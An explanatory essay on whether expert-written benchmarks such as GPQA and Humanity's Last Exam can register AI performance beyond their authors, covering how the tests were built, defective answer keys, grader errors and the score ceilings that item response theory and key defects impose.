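# Whether expert-written benchmarks can register performance beyond their authors

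## How experts write a test and what "beyond its authors" can mean

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence research, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers run a system on the whole set and publish the share it gets right, so that others can compare systems and track progress. Language models, which generate the text in products such as ChatGPT, got through school and undergraduate material quickly, so researchers turned to specialists for harder questions. Two of the best-known sets that resulted are GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions and appeared in November 2023, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which appeared in January 2025 and covers more than a hundred subjects. In both, the experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answers. Such a test measures a system against its authors' knowledge, and it is not clear what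 happens to the score when the system surpasses that knowledge.

Suppose a chemist writes a question about a titration, makes an arithmetic error, and records the answer as 25 millilitres when the correct answer is 10. One system taking the test makes the same error and answers 25, while another solves the problem correctly and answers 10. The first system earns the point and the second doesn't, so anyone who reads only the scores will think the first is better at chemistry.

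### Items, keys and marking

An *item* is one benchmark question together with the answer that counts as correct. The *answer key*, or key, is the set of all those answers, or of the automatic tests that replace them when the task is to write a program. An item is *defective* if its entry in the key is wrong, or if its question is ambiguous or omits an assumption the solver needs. The chemist's titration is defective because its entry in the key is wrong.

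GPQA uses multiple-choice questions with four options. Vals AI, a company that tests new models, shows a typical one on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must pick the energy difference that would let an observer tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy uncertainty of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the first option is larger.

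Vals AI asks the model to reason step by step and end with a sentence of the form "The correct answer is", followed by a letter. A program finds that sentence and compares the letter with the key. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the UK government's code for running the test, defines the score as the share of items answered correctly. The reasoning isn't marked, so a correct letter reached through faulty physics earns full credit, and random guessing would score about 25% on average.

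One of GPQA's real questions closely resembles the invented titration. It is among five solved examples that one version of the prompt shows the model, as patterns of good reasoning, before the question it has to answer. In the example, which Vals AI reprints, a pellet of 0.056 grams of iron is placed in 10 millilitres of hydrobromic acid, and the solver must say at what volumes of permanganate solution the reactions finish. The keyed answer is 25 and 35 millilitres. But the pellet holds a thousandth of a mole of iron, the acid holds a thousandth of a mole of bromide, and by the worked solution's own ratios one permanganate ion reacts with five ions of either. Each should therefore use up 10 millilitres, which puts the two points at 10 and 20. No option offers that pair, so a solver who did the sum correctly would have no answer to choose. The acid is also enough to dissolve only half of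 the iron.

HLE relies mostly on *exact-match* items, which the system must answer with a number or short expression of its own. Since the same quantity can take several forms, a plain comparison of text would reject many correct answers. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that launched the test, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to compare answers with the key. In the example they print, the key is a fraction in cosines, a model answers with a fraction in cotangents, and the judge uses a half-angle identity to work out that the two are equal. They instruct the judge not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the keyed one. This keeps the judge from overruling an expert, but it also means that, by design, a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

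A judge makes a *grader error* when it rejects a correct answer even though the item and its key are sound. A better judge will fix this, but no judge that only compares answers with the key can fix a wrong key.

### How GPQA came about

David Rein, Betty Li Hou, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues released GPQA in a paper. MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond*, an entry in a catalogue of scientific benchmarks, dates the paper to 20 November 2023. The name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a clever outsider should not be able to answer the questions by searching the web. The main set has 448 items in biology, physics and chemistry.

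An expert wrote each question. A second expert in the same field then tried to answer it without the key and gave feedback, and the author revised the question once. A third expert tried the revised version. The second and third experts are called *validators*. If a validator independently reaches the author's answer, the question probably has one objective answer and the author probably found it. If the validator reaches a different answer, either the question is defective or the validator made a mistake. The GPQA team read the validators' responses to tell these cases apart, and in about a quarter of the disagreements the validators themselves stated or described their mistakes.

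A single round of revision can leave errors in a question. One quantum computing question referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state. The second validator correctly objected to the wording, since only quantum channels have Kraus operators, but the revision round was already over and the wording stayed.

Three non-experts, highly skilled people working outside their own field, then tried each question with free use of the web. They spent over half an hour on each question on average, with large bonuses as an incentive. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later paper that uses GPQA as test material, they scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

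The team used these results to select GPQA Diamond, the 198-item subset that nearly everyone now reports. An item qualified if at most one of the three non-experts got it right and either both validators gave the keyed answer or one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a validator can choose the keyed answer for the wrong reason, and no one brought the question writers and validators together to check how often that happened.

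Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the rough budget for each question was two hours: half an hour for the author, 15 minutes for each of two validators and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts. That comes to about $200 a question, and the whole project cost about $120,000 before the lead author's salary. Each further check on the answer key costs money that could have bought more questions, which is one reason even careful test makers stop checking at some point.

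When Diamond launched, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39% on it. By 1 September 2026, the top entry on Vals AI's list had scored 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

### How HLE came about

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI built HLE because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that had been hard a few years earlier. Phan and colleagues described HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", where closed-ended means that every question has one checkable answer. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, on 29 January 2026 under the names of the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium. That version replaced "final" with "expert-level"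 in the description.

Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. The offer of co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool attracted them, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. About a quarter of all questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* first had to show that current AI systems failed their question. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored them against a rubric and suggested changes. In a second round, organisers and the more thorough reviewers chose from roughly 6,000 candidates, which led to a public set of 2,700. The makers then paid outsiders to report errors, removed questions with confirmed errors and questions that a web search could answer,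 and replaced some of them from a reserve. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* gives 3 April 2025 as the date the set became final, at 2,500 questions. The makers also keep a private set, which they can use to check whether a system has merely learnt the public questions.

HLE differs from GPQA mainly in what its reviewers did. A GPQA validator had to answer the question. An HLE reviewer read the question with its answer and a written solution, usually in three to five minutes, and the instructions excused anyone who lacked the background or would have needed more than five minutes to solve it. This is closer to peer review than to validation, but another method would probably not have worked for a set this broad, because few people are able and willing to check a question on, for example, hummingbird bones. Around the release, auditors from American universities did some stricter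 validation on samples of the set. *FrontierScience* (2026), a later and much smaller set of science problems, uses a method between the two. An independent expert checks the question, the answer and the solution, and the question is dropped if author and reviewer cannot agree.

### Four senses of "beyond its authors"

In both versions, "Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) claims only that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, and adds that it would not by itself suggest an ability to do research. People who talk about systems surpassing their examiners usually mean more than expert-level performance, and they do not all mean the same thing.

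"Beyond its authors" may mean that a system scores higher than other experts do. The comparison is with the *expert baseline*, the share of questions on which experts other than the question's author agree with the answer key, which was 65% for the questions GPQA's team collected. A test with an answer key can easily register a higher score, since a system can correctly answer questions that the validators missed. The gap is harder to interpret, because a validator who spends fifteen minutes on someone else's question, perhaps in a neighbouring speciality, is working below their best.

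A system may also outdo any single author across the whole set. HLE has one question about the tendons that attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, one that requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and one about closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms as the Tiberian tradition pronounced them. Hardly anyone could answer all three. With 2,500 items from about 1,000 people, a contributor who could answer only his or her own questions would score about 0.1%. A system at 50% would have far more breadth than any such person, though somebody already knew every answer that earned it a point. A high score can therefore show that one system has gathered much of the knowledge that about a thousand people put into the key. HLE fits this sense best of the four.

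When a system is right and the answer key is wrong, the system loses a point, and on the score sheet the loss looks like any other mistake. Someone has to rework the item to discover that the system was right, so the evidence comes from that review and not from the score. Until then, disagreement with the key doesn't prove much. Phan and colleagues report several HLE questions where one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that was essential to confirming the answer. A system that confidently contradicts the key may know more chemistry than the person who wrote it, or it may not know about a paper like that one.

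Lastly, people may mean that a system can do what no human can yet do. The way experts write tests prevents the tests from measuring this. HLE's instructions require answers that are "known or solvable", so an open problem cannot become a question until someone has solved it. Reviewers also had to discard "Give a proof of..." questions, because nobody could mark them automatically.

Questions from unpublished research are one partial exception. HLE accepts them, including questions about results that a contributor knows only from their own experiments. If a system with no laboratory worked out such a result from theory alone, it might well have done something that no person could, but it would receive one point, the same as a system that guessed correctly. To register the ability itself, a test needs a way to check answers that its authors do not already have. This is possible for some problems.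 For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even someone who could never have found them.

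## What a test with a perfect key could show

If every question in a test is sound and every answer in its key is correct, a system that always gives the true answer will score 100%. Such a test can remain useful above the score human experts reach, even though experts wrote it, because the expert baseline comes from people answering other people's questions. An author knows more about a question than someone who meets it for the first time.

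### Why experts score below the key

An author usually builds a question around a result he or she already knows, while a validator sees only the finished question and has to find the answer. The author also chooses the topic, normally from a narrow speciality, and two organic chemists in the same department may know quite different reactions. GPQA allowed a validator fifteen minutes, whereas the author took years to learn the material.

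The GPQA team raised its expert baseline from 65% to 74% by discounting the mistakes that validators had acknowledged. If the key were perfect, the remaining 26% would be validators' unnoticed mistakes.

Pooling questions from many authors makes a perfect score harder for any one person to achieve. Suppose a hundred authors write ten questions each, and every author can answer all of their own questions and 65% of everyone else's. Each would score just over 65% on the whole set. The test could then measure almost 35 points of improvement beyond the score of any single author.

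Scores on GPQA Diamond did keep rising in this way. In September 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was the first model to beat them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and o1 scored 77.3% on a single attempt. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5% and xAI's Grok 4 at 87%, each with a standard error of about two points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored 96.3%, about 26 points above OpenAI's experts.

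### Which expert figure to compare with

Next to those results, Artificial Analysis prints scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Both scores are for the wider set of questions, not for Diamond. At most one of the three non-experts got each Diamond question right, so their average on Diamond cannot be above 33.3%.

Replacing the 65% with the validators' own score on Diamond would be worse, because the GPQA team used the validators' answers to choose the Diamond items. A validator's lucky guess helped keep an item in the set, and an unexplained miss removed it.

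The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that all questions are equally hard and that each validator independently has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. Both validators are then right on about 42 questions in every 100, and exactly one is right on about 45 more. If the other validator made a demonstrable mistake on a quarter of those 45, another 11 questions qualify. On the roughly 54 questions kept, 89% of the validators' answers match the key. A new expert would still get 65% of these questions right, because by assumption they are no easier than the rest.

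OpenAI's experts don't have this problem, since nobody used their answers to pick the questions. Their score of just under 70% is the better baseline for Diamond, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts or the time they had. The score also suggests that most of the questions experts miss on Diamond are answerable. For each question in the set, at least one validator had reached the keyed answer, yet OpenAI's experts missed about three in ten.

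HLE has no baseline of this kind. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that human experts score "around 90% in their respective domains", when the best AI system scored 48.4%. The article gives no source for the 90%, and no study that measured it has come to light. Phan and colleagues refer to an "expert human frontier" in their abstract but give no number for it there. HLE's review process could hardly have produced a human score, since the reviewers could see the answers. Measuring one would require giving specialists in more than a hundred subjects unseen questions from their own fields. The true figure may well be near 90%, but for now any comparison between it and a model's HLE score relies on a number of unknown origin.

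### The difficulty ceiling

Even a test with a perfect key has a *difficulty ceiling*, the point at which a system solves every item and the test can't register further gains. Scores flatten some way before that point, and a model from educational testing shows how quickly.

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and places both on one scale. In the simplest version, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits to Rasch in 1960, the chance P that a system solves an item is

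P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability and difficulty are equal, P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. P depends only on the difference between them, so a system whose ability is three units above an item's difficulty has the same chance whether the item is about cell biology or quantum optics.

Suppose a test has 198 items, as GPQA Diamond does, and all of them are as hard as the hardest one. The table shows a system as its ability rises above their difficulty in steps of two units.

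| Units above the items | Expected score | Items solved, of 198 | Information per item, P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 144.8 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 188.6 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 196.7 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 197.8 | 0.001 |

Each step is the same gain in ability, but the step from 1 to 3 adds 44 items to the score, the step from 3 to 5 adds 8, and the step from 5 to 7 adds about 1. The differences would be smaller on a real test, which also contains easier items that a strong system solves almost every time.

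The last column shows how much information one response gives about the system's ability. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, this information is greatest when the system is about equally likely to succeed or fail, and it shrinks when either outcome is nearly certain. Between 3 and 5 units, the information per item falls from 0.045 to 0.007, so measuring the stronger system's ability with the same precision would take almost seven times as many items.

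In a single run, a system 5 units above the items would get a perfect score about one time in four, and a system 7 units above them about five times in six. Someone who saw one perfect score could not be very confident which of the two had produced it.

Multiple choice compresses the scale further, because a system can guess answers it doesn't know. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula then needs an extra parameter for guessing. With four options, a system 3 units above the items would score 96.4% instead of 95.3%, and a further gain of 2 units would add only 6 items. GPT-6 Astra's score is almost exactly 96.4%. If Diamond's key were perfect and its items all about equally hard, a system 2 units ahead of Astra could show its lead only on the seven or so items that Astra still misses.

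The published scores look much as this model would predict. The top 15 models on Vals AI's list are within 2.8 points of each other, a difference of five or six items. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is ninth, behind two of Google's lighter models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash, which cost less than a sixth as much per token. Yet Fable 5.1 led the broader index of about ten tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in the same week. The two companies also report slightly different scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3% from Artificial Analysis and 94.4% from Vals AI. That difference is almost as large as the gap between first and third place on Artificial Analysis' own list.

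A test is saturated when its best scores are near the ceiling and it no longer separates the systems that earn them. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the current version of the index, lists GPQA Diamond among the legacy tests, so newer models may never get a comparable score.

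### Gains that miss the items

The one-parameter formula assumes that a more able system has a better chance on every item, but real systems can be much stronger in some subjects than in others. When o1 overtook the experts on Diamond, it scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The test was close to its difficulty ceiling in physics but could still have measured a lot of progress in chemistry. The overall score of 77.3% did not show this difference.

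A test can also miss progress if it has no items at the relevant difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. For the tests that don't involve long tasks with tools, they ran twelve models of very different strength on each question, up to 32 times each, and fitted the item response model to the results. They then looked for gaps in the difficulty scale where there were no items. If a system improves only within such a gap, its score may not change, and they prove that in the worst case no amount of repeated testing will reveal the gain.

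By this measure, GPQA Diamond does well. Its widest gap covers 6.6% of the range between its easiest and hardest questions, compared with 17.9% for the 30-question AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition that developers often use to monitor training. But every test also has a gap with no upper end above its hardest question, and the same reasoning applies there. Repeating a test reduces chance errors on its existing questions but doesn't add harder ones.

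There is some dispute about how sharply the information drops. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) computed it at several levels of ability and found that, for the strongest and weakest models, a large share of items carried almost none. This collapse largely disappeared when the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the estimated difficulties, since an item that looks too easy might be harder than estimated. That is a reason to be less certain that any single item is uninformative, but it doesn't help a test whose items are all too easy for the systems taking it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the usual remedy of choosing items whose difficulty is close to the system's ability, but for the strongest systems, someone has to write those items first.

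### Can authors write questions they could not solve?

Authors have to know an answer before they can put it in the key, so their own ability probably limits how difficult most questions in GPQA and HLE can be. But that ability is a good deal higher than an expert baseline suggests, because a question can rest on a result that took its author a year to establish, even if a validator gets only fifteen minutes for it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe for reasoning tests as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can finish in several hours, and argues that it is now obsolete. It suggests, among other things, keeping the format and making the tasks longer.

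Authors can sometimes work backwards from an answer to a question they could not have solved themselves. A mathematician can differentiate a complicated function, which is routine, and ask for the integral of the result, which may be very hard to find. A chemist who has made a compound knows its structure and can ask a solver to deduce it from the compound's spectra, even if the chemist could never have done so.

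An author who knows one correct answer may not know whether it is the only one. Calculus guarantees that any two functions with the same derivative over an interval differ by a constant, so the mathematician's answer is the only one, up to a constant. The chemist has no such guarantee. A second structure might fit the same spectra, and he may be unable to rule it out because he can't solve the problem forwards. Working backwards is therefore most reliable where a theorem guarantees a single answer, which excludes most of what specialists in biology or history would want to ask. The author also can't tell how hard the question is, because a better solver may see a shortcut that the author missed.

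A test can also go beyond its author's unaided ability by asking for the result of a long computation. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover a chessboard with 32 dominoes. Nobody would count them by hand, but an author can write a short program to do it and put the number in the key. It is debatable whether such a question is beyond the author, since the author solved it with a computer. A system that can run code will do the same in seconds. A system that can't has to recall the number, use a formula, or do a long calculation without a mistake, and only some of that is the expertise the test is supposed to measure.

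Two authors can also combine what they know. If a question needs one step from a crystallographer and another from a statistician, both might fail to answer it alone, although each can check their own step. Each such pair slightly raises the highest level of performance the test can measure, but test makers have to find pairs who can write a sensible question together.

Having a language model write the questions doesn't help much either. Sun and colleagues had one rewrite existing questions to fill the widest gaps in eight benchmarks, and three new items per benchmark shrank the three widest gaps by 21% to 39% in total. But they aimed each new item at the midpoint between two existing ones, which did not raise the top of the test. Human experts also reviewed the final items, and they would face the same difficulty as an author with a question above their own level.

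Epoch AI avoids relying on an author's answers by collecting unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. When the answers do come from an author, harder questions make the key harder to trust, because a validator who can't solve a question can't confirm its answer either. The hardest questions in a set are the only ones that still separate the best systems, and they tend to be the ones the fewest people can check.

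## The ceiling set by wrong answers in the key

A system that always gives the true answer still loses a point wherever the answer key is wrong, so it cannot score 100%. The highest score it can reach is the *key ceiling*. On a test with one wrong entry in ten, the ceiling is about 90%. The ceiling depends on how many items are defective and how often a system happens to give the keyed answer on those items anyway.

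### Kinds of defect

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in June 2024) is a detailed catalogue of defects in MMLU, the broad exam that HLE's makers considered too easy. Students had collected MMLU's questions from textbooks, practice exams and quiz sites. For the paper, 14 experts re-examined 5,700 of the 14,042 questions, a random 100 from each of 57 subjects. They checked whether the question and the options were clear, how many options were right, and whether the key named the right one. They also searched for each question's source to compare its answer with the key. The team called the re-annotated set MMLU-Redux.

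Sometimes the key is wrong. One virology question in MMLU asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and the keyed answer is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. The textbook quiz that the question came from has a different answer.

Ambiguous wording is harder to spot because the question may look fine to someone who already knows what it means. Several security studies questions used abbreviations such as "HM" and "TNC" without spelling them out, though earlier questions in the source textbook had defined them. A reader who takes an abbreviation to mean something else may correctly answer the question as they understood it and get no credit.

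A clearly worded question can also leave out an assumption that its answer depends on. Some of MMLU's algebra questions concern rings, which are sets whose elements can be added and multiplied much as whole numbers can. Most modern authors require a ring to contain an element that works like the number 1, but some older authors don't. The even numbers, for example, form a ring only under the looser definition. A few of MMLU's keyed answers are correct only under the looser definition, which the questions don't mention.

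When an item has several right answers but the key accepts only one, it marks solvers who choose another as wrong. The key to one logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, although both formulas are true exactly when F and L are true and C is false. Test makers can introduce this defect while fixing another problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, includes extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong, but *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that some of them were also correct.

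Copying can introduce errors after the author has finished writing a question. In one psychology question, a person or program changed the correct option from 0.12 to 0.42, leaving no right answer. In astronomy, powers of ten lost their superscripts, so 10¹⁶ became 1016. Researchers writing for the Stanford AI Lab found a similar problem in Thai exam questions, where text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three.

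Copying a question into a benchmark can remove the right answer. MMLU allows four options, and when its makers cut down questions that had five, they sometimes dropped the correct one. The options for one chemistry question, on the number of energy levels of the manganese-55 nucleus, are 3, 5, 8 and 4. None is correct, because the nucleus has a spin of 5/2, which gives six levels in a magnetic field.

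After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions were erroneous. Only about a fifth of these had a plain wrong answer in the key, and unclear questions were the largest group. The errors were unevenly spread. Experts found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions, 33 of them wrong answers, and none in nine other subjects. The count also depends on judgement. When three annotators checked the same five subjects, they agreed perfectly on which formal logic questions were faulty, but their agreement in human sexuality was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

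The 6.49% error rate can't be carried over to GPQA or HLE. Both use newly written questions, so they should have fewer copying errors. But their questions are much harder, and an author is more likely to get a hard question wrong.

### Errors in the marking

The Stanford AI Lab's example of a grader error is a program that expects "4" and rejects "$4.00". The same researchers had people inspect the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as marked by a widely used evaluation suite. About 30 had problems, of which about 28 were in the marking, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong key.

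Marking problems are easier to fix than wrong answers in the key. The evaluator can correct the marking program and mark the stored responses again, while correcting the key on GPQA or HLE takes an expert in the field.

Some answers in a key are only approximately right. The key to one MMLU accounting question gives $242,000, but the exact result is $241,843. This does little harm on a multiple-choice test because the solver picks the closest option. On an exact-match test, a system that gave the exact result could lose the point, and people could disagree about whether the key or the grader was at fault.

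### What defects do to a score

Let e be the share of defective items, a the system's accuracy on the sound ones, and m its *matching rate*, which is how often it gives the keyed answer on defective items. Suppose a test has 100 items and e is 18%, which is lower than one expert check of HLE's chemistry and biology questions found. A system that answers 90% of the 82 sound items correctly earns 73.8 points from them on average. On the other 18 items it earns a point only when it gives the keyed answer. Adding the two parts gives the expected score S:

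S = (1 − e)a + e·m

A system that is always right has a = 1. If it also never matches the key on a defective item, then m = 0 and it scores 1 − e, or 82% in the example, which is the simplest form of the key ceiling.

Defects also narrow the gaps between scores below the ceiling. With m = 0, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 73.8% and one with 80% scores 65.6%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.2. The formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − e, whether the systems are strong or weak. The two systems stay in the same order as long as they have the same matching rate.

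On a test with four options, m is rarely zero, and its value depends on the defect. Suppose the key names a wrong option and the true answer is also on the list. A system that answers correctly never matches the key, while one that picks a wrong option at random matches it a third of the time. So m is (1 − a)/3, which is 3.3% for the system at 90% and 6.7% for the one at 80%. Because the weaker system matches the key more often on these questions, the gap shrinks further, from 8.2 points to 7.6.

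If no option is right, even a perfect system has to guess, so its chance of matching the key, m, is about 25%. If all 18 defective items were like this, the ceiling would be 86.5%. If two options are right and the key lists only one, a perfect system that chooses between them at random has an m of 50%, and the ceiling would be 91% if all 18 items were of this kind.

The table applies this to the MMLU estimates. The shares come from Gema and colleagues, and the matching rates are assumptions about a system that always knows the truth. The 50% rate for unclear questions is the least certain, because it assumes the system works out the author's meaning half the time.

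| Defect | Share of MMLU's items | Assumed matching rate | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 50% | 1.24 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 25% | 0.11 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0% | 0 |

The system would recover about 2.3 of the 6.5 points, which puts the ceiling near 95.8% instead of 93.5%. Counting every defect as a lost point therefore understates the ceiling.

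The virology scores in the comparison by Gema and colleagues illustrate the formula. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the questions and 91% on the sound ones. If both figures describe the same hundred questions, it got about 39 of the 43 sound questions right and matched the key on about 21 of the 57 defective ones, a matching rate of about 37%. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 57% overall but 93% on the sound questions, so it matched the key on only about 17 of the defective ones. Claude's three-point lead therefore came entirely from the defective questions.

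The paper overstates this reversal. Llama rose from 16th place to joint first once the team removed the faulty questions, but the first ranking covered dozens of models and the second only ten. Llama also led Claude by a single question on the sound questions.

Another two figures in the same comparison can't both be right. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions and 43% on the sound ones. The experts found 83 sound questions in their sample of 100, so GPT-4 missed about 47 of them. The subject has only 131 questions, so a system that missed 47 could score at most 64% overall. Something other than the keys, perhaps a failure to read the model's answers, must have produced one of the figures. The claim that errors reorder the models is plausible, but this table is weak evidence for it.

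A system that has seen a defective item online with its key may also repeat the wrong answer and earn the point. In their audit of 12 multiple-choice tests, Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear word for word online and lower on badly written ones. They used language models to flag both problems, and their flags agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the tendencies are more reliable than the exact figures.

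If the grader rejects a share g of the correct answers to sound items, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − e)(1 − g)a. With e at 18% and g at 2%, the ceiling falls from 82% to about 80.4%. On GPQA, g should be close to zero, because the grading program only has to find the letter of the chosen answer.

### Expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling

The formula requires an estimate of e, but a full audit of a hard test is expensive. In a post on an NYU site, David Rein, GPQA's lead author, proposed estimating e from data his team already had. People on Twitter had pointed to a flawed GPQA question and doubted the whole set. Rein replied that there were probably many more mistakes, and that up to a third of the questions his team had collected might contain one.

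Rein based his estimate on how often validators agreed with the key. They agreed on 65% of the questions, so up to 35% could be defective. Agreement rises to 74% after allowing for mistakes the validators acknowledged, which leaves up to 26%. He suggested treating 74% as the ceiling for the full collection and not reading much into differences between models above it. He assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to reproduce mistakes in the key.

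In his view, mistakes in a test reduce its range at the top but do not invalidate the scores below. This is mostly right, although the formula shows that mistakes also shrink the gaps between lower scores. A test with 26% defective items would still rank weak systems correctly if their matching rates were similar, but the measured gaps between them would be only about three quarters of their true size.

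Validators' agreement with the key is an imperfect estimate of 1 − e because validators can also get sound items wrong. Their agreement follows the same formula, with v, their accuracy on the sound items, in place of a. If they never match the key on a defective item, an agreement of 74% means that 26% of the items are defective when v is 100%, about 18% when v is 90%, and none when v is 74%. The questions are very difficult, and Rein expects even experts in the right field to get many sound ones wrong, so v is very unlikely to be 100% and 74% probably understates the ceiling.

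Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, because a validator who happens to match a wrong key makes a defective question look sound. If validators answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on 25% of the defective ones, 74% agreement would mean that nearly 35% of the questions were defective. So 26% isn't strictly an upper limit on the share of defective questions, although it is hard to believe that both assumptions hold at once.

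The GPQA team chose the Diamond items for agreement between validators and the answer key. A validator can still reach the keyed answer for the wrong reason, so Rein's NYU post puts the share of sound items between 74% and 100%. The upper figure assumes that validators always agreed for the right reason. The lower figure is the agreement before selection, and Rein thinks selection can only have improved it. He guesses that accidental agreement is rare, but calls this an intuition with no measurement behind it.

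By a rough calculation, just under 2% of the questions on which two validators both matched the key would be defective, or about four in a set of 198. This assumes that 18% of the collected questions were defective, and that validators gave the keyed answer on 85% of the sound questions and 25% of the defective ones. Overall agreement would then be 74%, as the team found. If two validators answer independently, about 59% of all questions would be sound and have two matches, and about 1.1% would be defective and have two matches.

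The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. If a question's author learned a common misconception in graduate school, the validators may have learned it too. In the extreme case, where the second validator matches every wrong key that the first one matched, the defective share rises to about 7%, or 14 of 198 items. The calculation also leaves out the Diamond items that only one validator matched. Questions with wrong keys also easily pass the team's filter, which kept only questions that most non-experts got wrong.

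Experts can sometimes work out the keyed answer to a defective question. The question that set off the dispute referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state and also had a misprint in one of the operators. The first validator admitted a careless mistake, accepted the keyed answer and wrote that a solver could have found it by elimination. A physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was clear despite the misprint, because the operators must satisfy a completeness condition. The item counts as defective in e, but its m is close to 1 for a solver this good.

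### What a high score says about the key

The formula also shows how large e, the share of wrong keys, can be for a given score S. If a system earned its score only by giving true answers, m is zero and S can't exceed 1 − e, so e is at most 1 − S. In the results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Diamond, so on this assumption at most about seven of the 198 keys are wrong.

This limit is much tighter than the validators could provide. Rein's lower figure of 74% would allow about 51 defective items in Diamond. The model's score rules out most of that range without anyone reworking a question, but only if its answers don't match wrong ones in the key.

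If it matches some of them, the limit on the share of defective items rises to (1 − S)/(1 − m), because a can't exceed 1.

| Matching rate on defective items | Largest possible share of defective items | Items out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 7 |
| 25% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 7.4% | 15 |
| 75% | 14.8% | 29 |
| 90% | 37% | 73 |

If a system matches 25% of the defective keys by guessing, the limit on defective items rises only from seven to ten. A high score is compatible with a badly flawed test only if the system matches defective keys most of the time. The figures in the table are maximums, because the model may have missed some of the seven items through its own mistakes. If every key were right, a system with a true accuracy of 96.3% would get the same score.

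Other evaluators' results suggest similar limits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the top entry on Vals AI's list, got 95.45%, or 189 of 198 items, which would allow up to nine wrong answers in the key. The highest score gives the tightest limit, but it is also the most likely to have been raised by luck, since evaluators have tested hundreds of models.

Sampling error matters if the 198 items represent all the questions GPQA's authors could have written by the same method. The standard error of a score S on n independent items is √(S(1 − S)/n). For 96.3% on 198 items, it is about 1.3 percentage points, or between two and three questions. A margin of two standard errors would raise the possible share of defective items from 3.7% to about 6.4%. For the 198 keys themselves, only variation between runs matters, because the set of questions is fixed.

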